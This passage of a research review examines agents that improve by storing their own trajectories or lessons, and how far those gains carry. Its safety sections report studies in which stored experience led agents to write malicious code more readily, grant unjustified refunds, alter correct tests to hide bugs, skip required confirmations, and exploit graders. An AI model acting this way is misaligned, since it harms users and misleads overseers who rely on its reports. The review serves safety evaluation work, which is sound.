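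Agent Workflow Memory, the only method in the table that learns from successes alone, did poorly with both backbones. With Opus 5, its best scores averaged 50.7, below the 53.4 of the agent without memory. With GPT-5 Mini, its learning gain was −2.9. When an agent hasn't been told the rules, failed attempts can be its main source of information about them, and an agent that keeps only successes has little to store if it rarely succeeds. Traj-Bootstrap also discards failures, so it may have the same problem. The table doesn't test this directly, because Agent Workflow Memory condenses its successes into workflows, while the raw histories include both successes and failures and involve no retrieval.

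The harness affected the results as much as the choice of memory did. Moving Opus 5 from OpenCode to Claude Code, the model developer's own harness, raised its average score from 53.8 to 62.3 and its learning gain from 21.3 to 27.1. If a study changes the harness and the memory together, the results don't show which one helped.

Li and colleagues also measured how much of the learning depended on seeing the same situation again. They reran the games whose situation changes, this time holding it fixed. Of seven models, Claude Sonnet 5 had the steepest learning slope when the situation was fixed (4.90) but ranked sixth when it changed (2.23). Qwen 3.8 Max ranked last when the situation was fixed (3.16) and first when it changed (3.57), although its results cover nine of the ten games. Someone who chooses a model using a test that repeats identical tasks could therefore choose the wrong one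 for work that varies.

Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game. The top players' best scores averaged 84.3 across the games, compared with 81.8 for the strongest agent, Opus 5 in Claude Code. But the human figure counts only the top player in each game, while the agent's is an average over three trials. Across all participants, the average score was 43.6 and the learning gain was 10.4, a smaller gain than that of most models in OpenCode.

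## Judging how far the improvement carries and whether it compounds

Sarukkai and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which each success helps the agent solve more tasks. If every success made the next ones more likely without limit, a small lead in experience could grow into a large lead in ability. Whether this happens depends on how much each new trajectory helps as the store grows, and on how well the experience transfers to other tasks, models and environments.

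In compound growth, the amount added at each step is proportional to the amount already there. A store of trajectories can't grow that way, because each attempt adds at most one trajectory. Any compounding would have to come from the store making the agent better at an increasing rate.

### How quickly the gains shrink

In ALFWorld, by contrast, improvement slowed. The agent solved 73% of the test tasks at the start, 84% after 100 training tasks and 89% after 3,500. The table shows the gain per training task in each stretch, with two other stores for comparison.

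| Store | First 100 tasks | Per task | Later tasks | Per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traj-Bootstrap | 11 points | 0.11 | 5 points over 3,400 tasks | 0.0015 |
| Traj-Bootstrap with both kinds of curation | 8 points | 0.08 | 12 points over 3,400 tasks | 0.0035 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5's trajectories, used by GPT-4.1-mini | 66 points | 0.66 | 3 points over 400 tasks | 0.009 |

A training task in the first hundred improved performance about 75 times as much as a later one, though the per-task figures are rough because the 84% is uncertain by about four points. After the first hundred, each doubling of the training tasks added only about one point. With curation, a larger share of the gain came after the first hundred tasks, but curation required five attempts per task.

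The last row comes from Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues, who collected the stronger model's trajectories in advance. Their system had no feedback loop, yet its gains shrank in the same way. The flattening therefore seems to come from retrieving examples from a growing store, whether the agent or another model fills it. The first hundred trajectories helped so much because the agent started with no examples.

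On InterCode-SQL and Wordcraft, most of the gain also came in the first quarter of the training tasks. Success sometimes fell within a single run because some new trajectories were harmful as examples.

### Why each success adds less than the one before

Sarukkai and colleagues attribute the flattening to how often the agent uses each example. On a task with 16 actions, the harness retrieves six examples 18 times, for a total of 108 retrievals. It therefore retrieves the average trajectory about once per task when the store holds 100 trajectories, but only about once every 29 tasks when it holds 3,115. A new trajectory also tends to replace one that was nearly as good, since ALFWorld has only six types of task.

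Another cause is that only solved tasks add examples, so more practice does little for the tasks the agent still fails. In ALFWorld and InterCode-SQL, one attempt with the grown and curated store solved about as many tasks as four or five attempts with only the seed examples. This suggests that the store mainly made the agent reliable at tasks it could already sometimes solve, although the totals could be similar even if the agent solved different tasks in each case.

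The curve in ALFWorld flattens partly because an agent at 89% has only 11 points left to gain. One way to allow for this is to use the odds of success, p/(1 − p), which have no upper limit. They rose from 2.7 to 5.3 over the first 100 tasks and then to 8.1 over the next 3,400. On average, each early task still raised the logarithm of the odds about 50 times as much as each later one. The curves for InterCode-SQL and Wordcraft flattened at 79% and 64%, with plenty of room left to improve.

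The agent also has little reason to explore. It runs at a low temperature, imitates whatever worked before, and gets the same reward for a roundabout solution as for a short one. Once it has a passable method, nothing in Traj-Bootstrap leads it to look for a better one. Other designs have a similar weakness. For example, the agent in *Learn2Play Bench* ruled out a whole class of gem combinations without trying them. Sarukkai and colleagues name the balance between exploring and reusing what works as a subject for future research.

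### The argument that experience does compound

Sarukkai and Zhang are more optimistic in their joint blog post. The first principle they draw from their two projects is "Experience compounds", meaning that each success is a resource for solving later problems. They expect an agent's competence to grow "autonomously, continually, and without human supervision".

A companion case is an agent that writes operators, the basic routines of machine-learning libraries. It writes them in STeP, a low-level language tied to a particular kind of hardware architecture. The agent generates several candidate programs, compiles and tests them, and keeps the correct, high-quality ones. To write a new operator, it retrieves relevant earlier solutions. The hard part is finding a correct program, because almost all possible programs are wrong.

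Compounding is more plausible here than in ALFWorld. The two-thousandth example of washing something contains hardly any new information, but a rare working program can show the agent how to use a language its backbone model probably learned little about in training. Other programs can also use the finished operators as a library, even if the agent never retrieves them again. Demonstrating compounding would require showing that solving the easier operators makes harder ones solvable, or makes each new one easier to find. The post includes no growth curve that shows this. It also leaves open how agents can avoid getting locked into narrow strategies, and how to rigorously evaluate systems that keep changing.

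The experiments support Sarukkai and Zhang's claim that the improvement compounds if "compounds" means only that later successes build on earlier ones, but their ALFWorld results contradict the claim if it means increasing returns.

### When more experience makes the agent worse

Outcomes can be worse than diminishing returns. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a sequence of 450 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of real software issues. They paused the learning at several checkpoints to retest the agent on the first 50 tasks and test it on 50 it had never seen.

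Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank both helped at first, but as their stores grew, success rates fell below those of an agent with no store, first on unseen tasks and later even on the early tasks the agent had started with. By the 400-task checkpoint, Agent Workflow Memory had 270 entries and ReasoningBank had 665. The better of the two solved 62% of the early tasks and 60% of the unseen ones.

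Song and colleagues' own system, Hippo, solved 86% and 82% with only 83 entries. It makes eight attempts at each training task, and a model judges whether each attempt succeeded and whether its reasoning was sound. If all eight pass, the system stores nothing. Otherwise, it compares the attempts and writes one lesson, including when it applies. In the last step, which Song and colleagues call consolidation, it looks up similar lessons in the store and adds or deletes entries to remove duplicates and conflicts. A version that only added lessons solved 72% and 66%, so much of the advantage came from consolidation.

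Consolidating lessons can also hurt performance. On WebArena, the agent solved 64.2% of tasks with no store, 70.1% when it only added lessons, and 72.9% with the full system. When the model could also keep rewriting old lessons, success fell to 54.6%, below the agent with no store. Repeated editing probably removes the details that made a lesson useful.

Song and colleagues suggest two reasons for the decline of the other stores. New entries compete with older ones for space in the prompt, so a useful lesson can remain in the store but no longer reach the agent. A mistaken lesson also does more damage the more often the harness retrieves it. The experiment used one task order and 50 test tasks, each worth two percentage points, so the exact size of the decline is uncertain. More importantly, all of these stores contained distilled lessons, whereas Traj-Bootstrap, which stores trajectories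 and has a nearly perfect success signal, was still improving slightly after 3,500 tasks.

Hippo also offers some evidence on whether a store can take an agent beyond what it could reach by retrying. On four of WebArena's sites, the agent without a store succeeded in 64.3% of attempts and solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. Hippo averaged 71.8% per attempt on the same sites, so overall it did not exceed what the agent could reach with eight attempts. Song and colleagues argue that researchers should always compare a self-improving agent with direct retries that get the same feedback.

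One group of tasks was an exception. The agent had to create a project on GitLab, a site for managing code, and add two people to it. Only one of eight attempts worked. In the other seven, the agent followed a link labelled "Invite team members and collaborators", which led to a help page. Hippo wrote a lesson about this, and the agent then succeeded in all eight attempts at each of four similar tasks. Without the store, it had failed all eight attempts at each. A single lucky success can therefore help the agent solve a whole family of similar tasks, and within such a family the improvement does compound.

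The improvement depends on the agent having solved the training task at least once. Lessons from training tasks it usually solved raised success on later tasks by 23 points, compared with 13 points for tasks it usually failed and only 3.3 for tasks it failed every time.

### A claim of recursive self-improvement

*RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim of this kind. "Recursive self-improvement" usually means that a system improves its own ability to improve. The paper's system explores unfamiliar software on its own and writes down what it learns, and the paper reports that open models using it outperform GPT-6 Astra.

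RSIAgent divides the work among three agents. A curriculum agent chooses what to practise, an actor agent does the exercise by writing programs, and a verifier agent checks the result. The actor then revises the memory, a collection of files that it can organize in any way. In the broad stage, the system works through about eight exercises related to the target task, up to four at a time. In the deep stage, it attempts the target task itself, updates the memory, practises whatever still seems uncertain and tries again. For the final test, the system freezes the memory and restarts the task.

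Zhu and colleagues used 82 desktop tasks from OSWorld 2.0 and 67 professional tasks from Agents' Last Exam. "Average score" gives partial credit, while "full credit" is the share of tasks the agent completed entirely.

| System | OSWorld: average score | OSWorld: full credit | Last Exam: average score | Last Exam: full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSIAgent without practice | 72.0% | 37.8% | 83.8% | 49.3% |
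| RSIAgent | 79.0% | 42.7% | 84.8% | 50.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not reported | 82.3% | 52.2% |

Most of RSIAgent's success against GPT-6 Astra came from the harness. Without practice, RSIAgent had a higher average score than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam and nearly matched it on OSWorld. With practice, RSIAgent earned full credit on four more tasks in OSWorld and one more in Agents' Last Exam.

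Even these gains are hard to interpret because of how Zhu and colleagues calculated the scores. They had new results after practice for only 41 of the 82 OSWorld tasks and 19 of the 67 others, and used the old score for the rest. In one documented batch, they chose tasks on which the agent had previously lost points, and some of those scores would have risen on a second try by luck alone. The new results also include retries, and the runs did not all have the same budget.

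The system also practises on the same task it is later scored on. This makes it closer to Reflexion, which retries failed tasks, than to an agent that prepares for new ones. For a single railway-booking task, the agent did eleven broad exercises, three attempts at the task and two further exercises, and ended up with 281 kilobytes of notes. That much practice may be worthwhile for a task someone will repeat many times, but it doesn't show that the notes would help with a different task.

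RSIAgent's process is recursive in the limited sense that what it has learned influences what it practises next. But the model's weights, the three roles and the rules for updating the memory stay as the researchers set them. Its failures also resemble those of simpler memory stores. In form-filling tasks, the verifier accepted answers that treated missing information as a "no", and the actor saved this as a rule and used it in later attempts.

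### How similar the new tasks have to be

In *Evo-Memory* (2025), Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois measured how the benefit of experience varies between kinds of task. They turned ten datasets into sequences of tasks and ran more than ten memory designs on them. ExpRAG, the simplest way of reusing relevant experience, saves each experience as text and retrieves the most similar ones for the next task. ReMem, their more elaborate system, also lets the agent prune and reorganize its memory while it works. The table shows average success in four multi-step environments, including ALFWorld.

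| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 32% | 57% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 30% | 49% |
| Mem0 | 31% | 50% |
| ExpRAG | 46% | 63% |
| ReMem | 50% | 78% |

ExpRAG beat every established memory system in these environments, and only ReMem did better. Several of the established systems were built to remember facts from conversations, which may be why they did little to help an agent that needed to know how to act. However, when Wei and colleagues saved failed attempts as well as successful ones, ExpRAG's success rate in ALFWorld with Gemini fell from 59% to 25%.

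The benefit was much smaller for questions the model answers in one step. ExpRAG raised the average score on mathematics, science and tool-use questions from 54% to 59% with Claude and from 59% to 60% with Gemini.

To find out why the benefit varied, Wei and colleagues measured how similar the tasks in each dataset were, using the distance of each task's embedding from the dataset's center. ReMem's gain was larger in datasets with more similar tasks, with a correlation of 0.72 for Gemini and 0.56 for Claude. Squaring these correlations shows that similarity accounts for about half of the variation between datasets with Gemini and a third with Claude, though these are loose estimates because there are so few datasets. The effect of similarity is also hard to separate from that of the number of steps, because the datasets with large gains, such as ALFWorld, involve many steps, while those with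 small gains, such as competition mathematics, have single answers.

Task order mattered too. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, ExpRAG averaged 57% with easy tasks first and 69% with hard tasks first, while ReMem averaged 77% and 81%. Wei and colleagues suggest that successes on hard tasks transfer better. A long solution may well contain the steps needed for several easier tasks, while a short one helps little with a hard task. But ReasoningBank did best on WebArena in the default order, which begins with easier tasks, so starting with hard tasks is not always better. It also can't help an agent that fails all the hard tasks.

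### Carrying experience between kinds of programming

*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between less similar tasks, using six programming benchmarks that ranged from short competition problems to repairs in large projects and machine-learning research. For each benchmark, the agent could retrieve three memories, all from the other five benchmarks. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5-mini solved at least once in three attempts, averaged over the benchmarks.

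| What the agent retrieved | Average |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.3% |
| Trajectories | 53.4% |
| Workflows | 53.8% |
| Summaries | 54.6% |
| General insights | 56.0% |

More abstract memories transferred better. Trajectories helped on four of the benchmarks, but lowered success on command-line tasks from 31.5% to 27.0% and on machine-learning research from 66.7% to 58.3%. In one case, the agent followed the commands in a trajectory about house prices and got an error because the details didn't fit the new task. A more general insight from the same benchmark, to check how the program would be evaluated before changing it, led to a success.

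These trajectories contained only commands and outputs, without the agent's reasoning, and they included failed attempts. Excerpts with the reasoning might transfer better. Still, the result fits Kim and colleagues' analysis of what the memories contributed. They had GPT-5 classify the tasks that the agent solved only with insights, and just 5.5% of the benefit came from a transferred algorithm. Most came from working habits such as inspecting the code first, making small changes, testing them and following the required output format. These habits apply to nearly all programming, but an agent needs to learn them only once. This kind of transfer can therefore give an agent a better start in a new field without making it improve any faster afterwards.

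### Carrying experience between models

A store of trajectories can transfer between models much more easily than between kinds of task. Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues gave Sonnet's trajectories to the open model Llama-3.3-70B as well as to GPT-4.1-mini. Llama's success rate rose from 50% to 87% in ALFWorld. In AppWorld, where tasks vary more, it rose from 11% to 32%, far below Sonnet's own 83%.

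An analysis of failures in AppWorld covered 53 tasks that Sonnet had solved but GPT-4.1-mini had failed with three examples in its prompt. A model reviewed the failures and found a cause related to the examples in 48 of them. In 33 of those, the examples didn't show something the task required, such as a particular command or a way of handling an error. So even an excellent store of examples helps mainly when it covers the operations a new task needs, and adding more examples of familiar operations won't supply the missing ones.

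Models can improve without experience from a stronger model. Kim and colleagues swapped insights among three models and measured single-attempt success on three of their benchmarks. GPT-5-mini solved 51.5% of tasks without memories, 51.8% with DeepSeek V3.2's insights, 52.8% with Qwen3-Coder's and 54.3% with its own. DeepSeek rose from 48.6% to 50.1% with GPT-5-mini's insights and to 51.1% with its own. Qwen gained about one point with either GPT-5-mini's insights or its own. The differences are small, but no model did better with another's insights than with its own.

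For a company that runs many agents, this means that one agent's discovery can quickly benefit the others, and that the system keeps what it has learned when its backbone model is replaced. Someone who tests a new model with an empty store could underestimate how well it will do with the existing store.

### When the agent lacks a tool

Experience doesn't let an agent take actions that its harness doesn't offer. *Mem2Evolve* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that learn from experience with agents that write their own tools. All used GPT-5-chat, and the paper's own agent, also called Mem2Evolve, started with only a web-search tool. On GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that can involve searching the web, reading files and calculating, a plain ReAct agent solved 18.5% and the best of four experience-based methods solved 19.8%. Alita, which writes tools but keeps no experience,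 solved 72.7%, and Mem2Evolve, which writes tools and keeps experience, solved 76.3%.

In ALFWorld, where the list of commands is fixed, the ranking reversed. The plain agent solved 86.9% of tasks, Alita 86.1% and the best experience-based method 93.4%, close to Mem2Evolve's 94.3%. The experience-based methods in this study mostly adjust prompts or choose among teams of agents, so they are only loosely comparable to a store of trajectories. But a store would also be limited by the agent's existing tools, unless people supplied new ones, as *EvoHarnessBench* did.

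Mem2Evolve also showed diminishing returns from stored experience. When Cheng and colleagues gave the system a memory built from part of a benchmark, a small memory brought most of the benefit. A memory built from GAIA improved results on seven other benchmarks about as much as one built from a quarter of each benchmark's own tasks. The GAIA memory included working tools, which are probably easier to reuse in a new setting than a record of actions.

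### Growing a store, improving the learning procedure and retraining the model

People use "self-improvement" for three processes that have different limits.

| Process | What changes | What stays fixed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing a store | The experience available to the agent | The model and the rules for learning | Clear gains on similar tasks, which shrink as the store grows |
| Improving the learning procedure | How the agent practises, stores and retrieves | The model | A few indirect signs |
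| Retraining the model | The weights | Usually the rules for learning | Gains from single rounds of training |

Traj-Bootstrap, Hippo and RSIAgent all add to a store of information as they work. People wrote the rules for what to save, how to find it and when to delete it, and those rules don't change as the agent completes more tasks. The agent has more stored information to use over time, but there is no evidence that it gets better at learning.

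Two results come close to an improvement in the learning procedure. During one exercise, RSIAgent found that other exercises had added notes to the memory since it last looked, and that updating the index from its old view would have left them out. It saved a reminder to check the current list of files before updating the index, which is a lesson about how to keep its own memory. In Mem2Evolve, experience made the agent better at building tools. Across three benchmarks, stored experience raised the average share of new tools that worked on the first try from 53.1% to 72.4% and halved the number of repairs per tool. Better tools let the agent attempt more tasks and gain more experience, so the improvement could compound, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether the cycle speeds up.

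Other researchers have built systems that change their own code or procedures. Zhu and colleagues mention the Darwin Gödel Machine, which modifies itself and tests the changes on programming benchmarks, and Hyperagents, in which an agent can rewrite the part of the system that makes the improvements. These systems are much closer to what people usually mean by recursive self-improvement than a system that adds notes to a folder.

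A fairly simple experiment could distinguish an agent that learns faster from one that just knows more. Researchers would put an experienced agent and a fresh one into an environment that is new to both, then compare how well they perform at the start and how quickly they improve. If the experienced agent starts higher but improves no faster, its experience has transferred but it has not become better at learning. None of the studies of growing stores described here made this comparison.

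Retraining avoids one cause of flattening, because an example can still influence the model even if the harness rarely retrieves it. This may partly explain why fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on its own stored successes worked better in ALFWorld than retrieving them. The other limits remain, since a task the agent never solves still adds nothing to the training data. Sarukkai and colleagues stopped after one round of retraining. If the retrained model repeatedly collected new trajectories and trained on them, the gain from each round would show whether the process compounds.

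## Watching for changes in safety as experience accumulates

An agent that learns from its own successes can become less safe while becoming more capable, because the harness keeps the trajectories that scored well and the agent imitates them. This can happen without any change to the model's weights or any attack on the system.

One cause of declining safety is a score that rewards the wrong behavior. If customers give high ratings whenever a support agent offers a refund, refunds will fill the agent's stored examples, and it may start offering them to people who only asked a question. Another cause is that successful trajectories show an agent how to carry out requests but rarely when to decline one. For example, all the training tasks in ALFWorld are legitimate, so an agent that refused one would fail it, and Traj-Bootstrap would discard the attempt.

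### A coding agent that refused less often

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent called SE-Agent with the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B. Over three rounds, the agent worked on 50 ordinary software repair problems from SWE-bench Verified and distilled strategies from its attempts. These strategies raised its success rate on 50 SWE-bench problems from 46% to 60%. The team also gave the model 160 requests for malicious code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark. It refused 99.4% of them without the strategies in its prompt and 54.4% with them. The share that counted as successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

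However, the two prompts differed in more than the strategies. One only described the model as a helpful coding assistant, while the other also instructed it to use past experience to help complete the current task. That instruction alone could make refusals less likely, and the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the strategies.

SE-Agent stores lessons, so the result doesn't carry over directly to agents that store trajectories. In a second experiment, closer to that case, Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B the memory of AgentNet, which saves both successful and failed trajectories and retrieves the relevant ones. After the agent gathered experience on HumanEval's programming problems, its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 46.3% to 11.9%, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 53.1% to 75.0%.

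### Shortcuts learned from ratings

Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents would choose what had scored well in the past over what the user needed. They wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model three past successes, three past failures and a new request. In one customer service case, a customer asked about the exchange policy. Past refunds had earned high satisfaction scores and past explanations had earned low ones, so the agent issued a refund. In a medical case, the user had been shot in the chest, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

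In one run, bad choices ranged from 14 of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 made 23, none of them in finance, and told the gunshot victim to call emergency services. A model judged the answers, and its totals were always within two cases of the human reviewers' totals.

Without the past experiences, none of the seven models made a bad choice, but this control may be less informative than it looks. The judge was instructed to assess whether memory had led the agent to an inappropriate decision. If it answered the same question for the control, it might not have counted a bad choice made without memory.

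The researchers wrote the experiences by hand to make the shortcut attractive, and the service prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The cases therefore show what models do with a biased store, but not how often ordinary use would produce one.

The team simulated 100 rounds of customer service to see whether a store of past experience could become biased through use. Qwen2.5-72B played both the agent and the customers. The harness saved each rating, and every ten rounds the agent answered ten test requests. Its behavior was stable at first, then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating for it, and favored refunds from then on.

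The simulated feedback may not have been neutral, since one rating prompt in the appendix describes a customer who gives a high score only if a salesperson lies about a product. The exact timing of the collapse also means little, because the test used one model and ten requests per check. Still, the logs show how a single rewarded mistake can change an agent's later behavior, much as one flawed record can spread through a store of examples when an agent imitates it.

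### Results for newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 newer models on the 40 cases. Its team overlaps with the original one, so this isn't an independent replication. The table shows the average share of bad choices across the models. In the last column, the prompt also contained a safety reminder.

| Setting | No memory | Past experiences | Past experiences and reminder |
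|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

This time the models made some bad choices in the control condition, which had no memory. In sales, they did so in about half of the cases, so the experiences explain only part of the 81%. In the other three settings, the experiences explain nearly all of the bad choices. Ten of the 11 models did worse with the experiences, and the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made no bad choices in any condition.

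The same model did become less safe in an independent study. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents built on seven models collect experience from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful ones. With Agent Workflow Memory, the rate of unsafe behavior rose for every model on all three safety benchmarks. On 100 harmful browser tasks, the rate rose from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o.

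The decline in safety came from the content of the experience, not from the longer prompt. GPT-4o's rate on the browser tasks rose from 37% to 51% with ReasoningBank, but was only 38% when Zhao, Zhang and colleagues replaced the retrieved lessons with equally long additions to the system instructions. Retrieving more items at a time made the agents less safe, even though each item was harmless.

Human reviewers also examined the cases in which experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved either general steps for completing a task or an action that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting something. In the household tests, however, between 18% and 39% of the changes occurred because the model learned the correct output format from the examples. Formatting errors had previously blocked the harmful task, so part of the apparent loss of safety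 was a gain in ability.

The decline in safety can also be small. Over more than 800 learning steps, the unsafe rate of an agent built on Qwen3-32B rose from about 52% to just over 55%, and it did not come back down.

Experience can also make agents safer. Liu, Yu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own core instructions. The team then gave one agent's revised instructions to four models and tested the models on 30 web pages containing hidden commands. The attacks succeeded less often against all four models, and the success rate against Qwen3-32B fell from 53% to 33%. The improvement probably came from the agents' exposure to posts about safety awareness, which made up 34 of the 100 most popular posts.

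### Raw records compared with written notes

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) compared giving an agent raw transcripts of harmless sessions with giving it notes the model had written about the same sessions.

In one experiment, the agent first repaired outdated software tests, which was the right thing to do. It then faced 50 cases in which the test was correct and the program was broken. In one case, a permission check gave unknown users administrator rights. The agent could not edit the program, so it should have left the failing test alone and reported the problem. Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test to hide the fault in 3% of attempts without memory, 1% with transcripts and 82% with notes. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, transcripts also raised the rate, from 11% to 45%.

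In another experiment, users told the agent to stop asking for confirmation during minor clean-up jobs. The agent later handled simulated high-stakes tasks, such as a change to a company's payments. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With transcripts as memory, the rate was between 10% and 60%, depending on the model and type of task, and with notes it was between 35% and 81%. When the task was to apply a batch of reviewed decisions, one of them harmful, Sonnet 4.6 acted without the check about 83% of the time with either form of memory.

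Transcripts were usually safer than notes in these experiments, which is mildly encouraging for agents that store trajectories. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports the opposite for personal assistants, where detailed records of past conversations reduced safety more than abstract memories did. Liang and colleagues also loaded the memory into every new task, whereas a harness that retrieves by similarity might leave out an irrelevant record.

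A more capable model isn't always safer. On ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass the tests only by violating the specification, notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Sonnet 4.6's by only 4 percentage points. The rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, rose only from 18% to 19%.

An agent that finds a shortcut past an automatic grader may keep using it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory between games and a hidden way to find the answer. Three of the five models exploited it, often after several games, and models that had exploited it once almost always did so again.

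### Repeating safety tests with the store loaded

The most direct check is to run a fixed set of safety tests at regular intervals with the current store loaded. As with tests of ability, the evaluator should repeat them with the store switched off, since much of the unsafe behavior in the sales cases occurred without it. A further run with filler text of the same length shows whether prompt length alone affects the results.

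The tests should include harmless requests, because an agent can also become too cautious. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues had agents learn from 50 harmful tasks along with the harmless ones. Storing refusals of the harmful tasks limited the rise in unsafe behavior but lowered success on legitimate work. Storing successful completions of the harmful tasks made safety worse.

A small test set can miss a large problem. If an agent passes all n tests, its true rate of unsafe behavior could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

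1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an agent handles all ten requests in the customer-service simulation safely, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of unsafe behavior is still 26%. With 160 requests and no failures, the bound is about 2%. The test requests also need to resemble the agent's real work, or the harness may not retrieve the records that lead to unsafe behavior.

The timing of tests also matters, since the simulated service agent changed within ten rounds. Shao and colleagues recommend testing each update before it goes into use, in a checklist they did not evaluate. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a benchmark that records every update can still miss a change, because the criterion for selecting updates may have changed too. Keeping the tests and their grading outside the agent's control is therefore safer.

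Tests of this kind detected the changes described above under controlled conditions. How much harm they would miss in real use is unknown.

### Reviewing and correcting stored items

A person who read the service agent's records could have spotted the unjustified refund, but most harmful items are harder to recognize. Liang and colleagues found that 93% of 599 notes were broader than the user's original instruction, but the breadth of a model's notes did not consistently predict how often it acted unsafely. Reading all 3,115 trajectories in a large ALFWorld store would also take more than 100 hours, at two minutes each.

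A simpler measure is to tell the agent that its memories are only for reference and that it must decide independently. In Shao and colleagues' 40 cases, this reminder lowered the average rate of bad choices from 71.8% to 51.4%. It also raised SE-Agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9% without reducing its success on programming problems. With the newer models, reminders helped most in sales, but two of the 11 models did worse there, each by two cases out of ten.

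In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared a safety prompt with a tool that lets the agent correct its memories. They gave nine models a mixture of accurate and misleading records, then simulated users who praised risky shortcuts and criticized caution. The agents either answered questions or carried out tasks with software tools. The table shows the average rate of unsafe responses in the third round.

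| Protection | Questions | Tasks with tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 90% |
| Safety prompt | 70% | 87% |
| Correction tool | 50% | 82% |

The correction tool helped more than the prompt, but half of the answers to questions were still unsafe. When answering questions, the agents could also search the web to check a memory, so the gain doesn't come from the correction tool alone. Most models became worse at identifying misleading records from one round to the next.

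On the tasks with tools, two Qwen models behaved unsafely about as often with no memory as with the misleading records. For those models at least, correcting the records could not have prevented most of the unsafe behavior. Xie and colleagues constructed the records deliberately, so the failure rates they measured don't show how often an agent's own experience would cause such failures.

### Recording origins and restoring an earlier store

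When a test reveals a problem, a record of where each memory entry came from helps people find the cause. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes that every entry carry a signed record of the user request, planning step and tool call that produced it. The harness could then quarantine entries from a suspect session and delete others when they expire. The design's effect on safety has not been measured.

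When new trajectories imitate stored ones, the record of each attempt should also list the examples in its prompt, so that people can find later trajectories that copied a bad example. The links that MemQ keeps between items could serve this purpose. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) discusses the related problem of incomplete deletion, which leaves traces of old content, and suggests checking that a record is still valid before showing it to the agent.

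If people can't identify the bad items, they can restore an earlier version of the whole store. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that logs every change and saves complete snapshots, so it can restore a past state without replaying the log. Traj-Bootstrap only adds trajectories, so saving a snapshot with each safety test would be simple. The restored store would lose the good trajectories collected since then, and the problem could develop again under the same success signal.

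Outsiders might also tamper with a store, which is another reason to record origins and keep clean copies.

Few systems can return to an earlier state. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory, found some form of rollback in only 27. Reversing effects outside the system is even rarer. Restoring last week's memory store can stop an agent from offering more unjustified refunds, but it doesn't recover money already paid.

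## Taking self-improvement into account when assessing autonomy

Developers, governments and independent researchers test how much AI models can do without human help, and whether that includes anything dangerous, such as carrying out a cyberattack. Each test measures one model in one harness on one day, but an agent that stores its trajectories keeps changing afterwards. For example, the success rate of Sarukkai and colleagues' household agent rose from 73% to 89% with the same weights and prompts.

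Developers usually review a model's risks when they train or release it. An agent's store of successful trajectories can grow without new training or a new release, so nobody has an obvious reason to test again. The developer may not know that the store exists, because a customer can keep it on their own computers.

### How much can change after a test

There are three main reasons to take this self-improvement seriously. First, growing a store is cheap. By the earlier estimate, the first 100 ALFWorld attempts, which brought most of the gain, would have cost about $4. Second, an agent can grow a store without access to the model's weights, so guarding the weights doesn't prevent it. Third, people can copy a store. Sarukkai and colleagues list portability between models among the advantages of learning in the prompt, and Llama gained a lot from Sonnet's trajectories. If 100 agents shared one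 store, each would need only 35 attempts to match Traj-Bootstrap's 3,500 in ALFWorld.

Self-improvement may not be a concern because the gains depend on conditions that often don't hold. The agent needs a success signal and practice tasks similar to the real ones, and a strong model may have little left to learn.

The protection that the first two conditions give depends on the danger. Someone who breaks into computer systems learns quickly whether an attempt has worked, and can practise on copies of the target's software. Developing a biological weapon would require waiting for laboratory results, which are slow and hard to interpret. A store of past successes is therefore probably a bigger concern for cyberattacks than for biology. It is also a bigger concern for one kind of task repeated many times than for general autonomy, because experience transfers poorly between dissimilar tasks.

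The evidence on strong models is mixed. Stored lessons added almost nothing to a good agent's performance on WebArena, where the sites resemble ones the model knows from training. But all 11 models that Li and colleagues ran in the OpenCode harness improved between episodes of unfamiliar games. The benefit seems to depend on how much the model already knows about the environment. A company's internal network may be more like an unfamiliar game than an online shop, so agents may improve there too.

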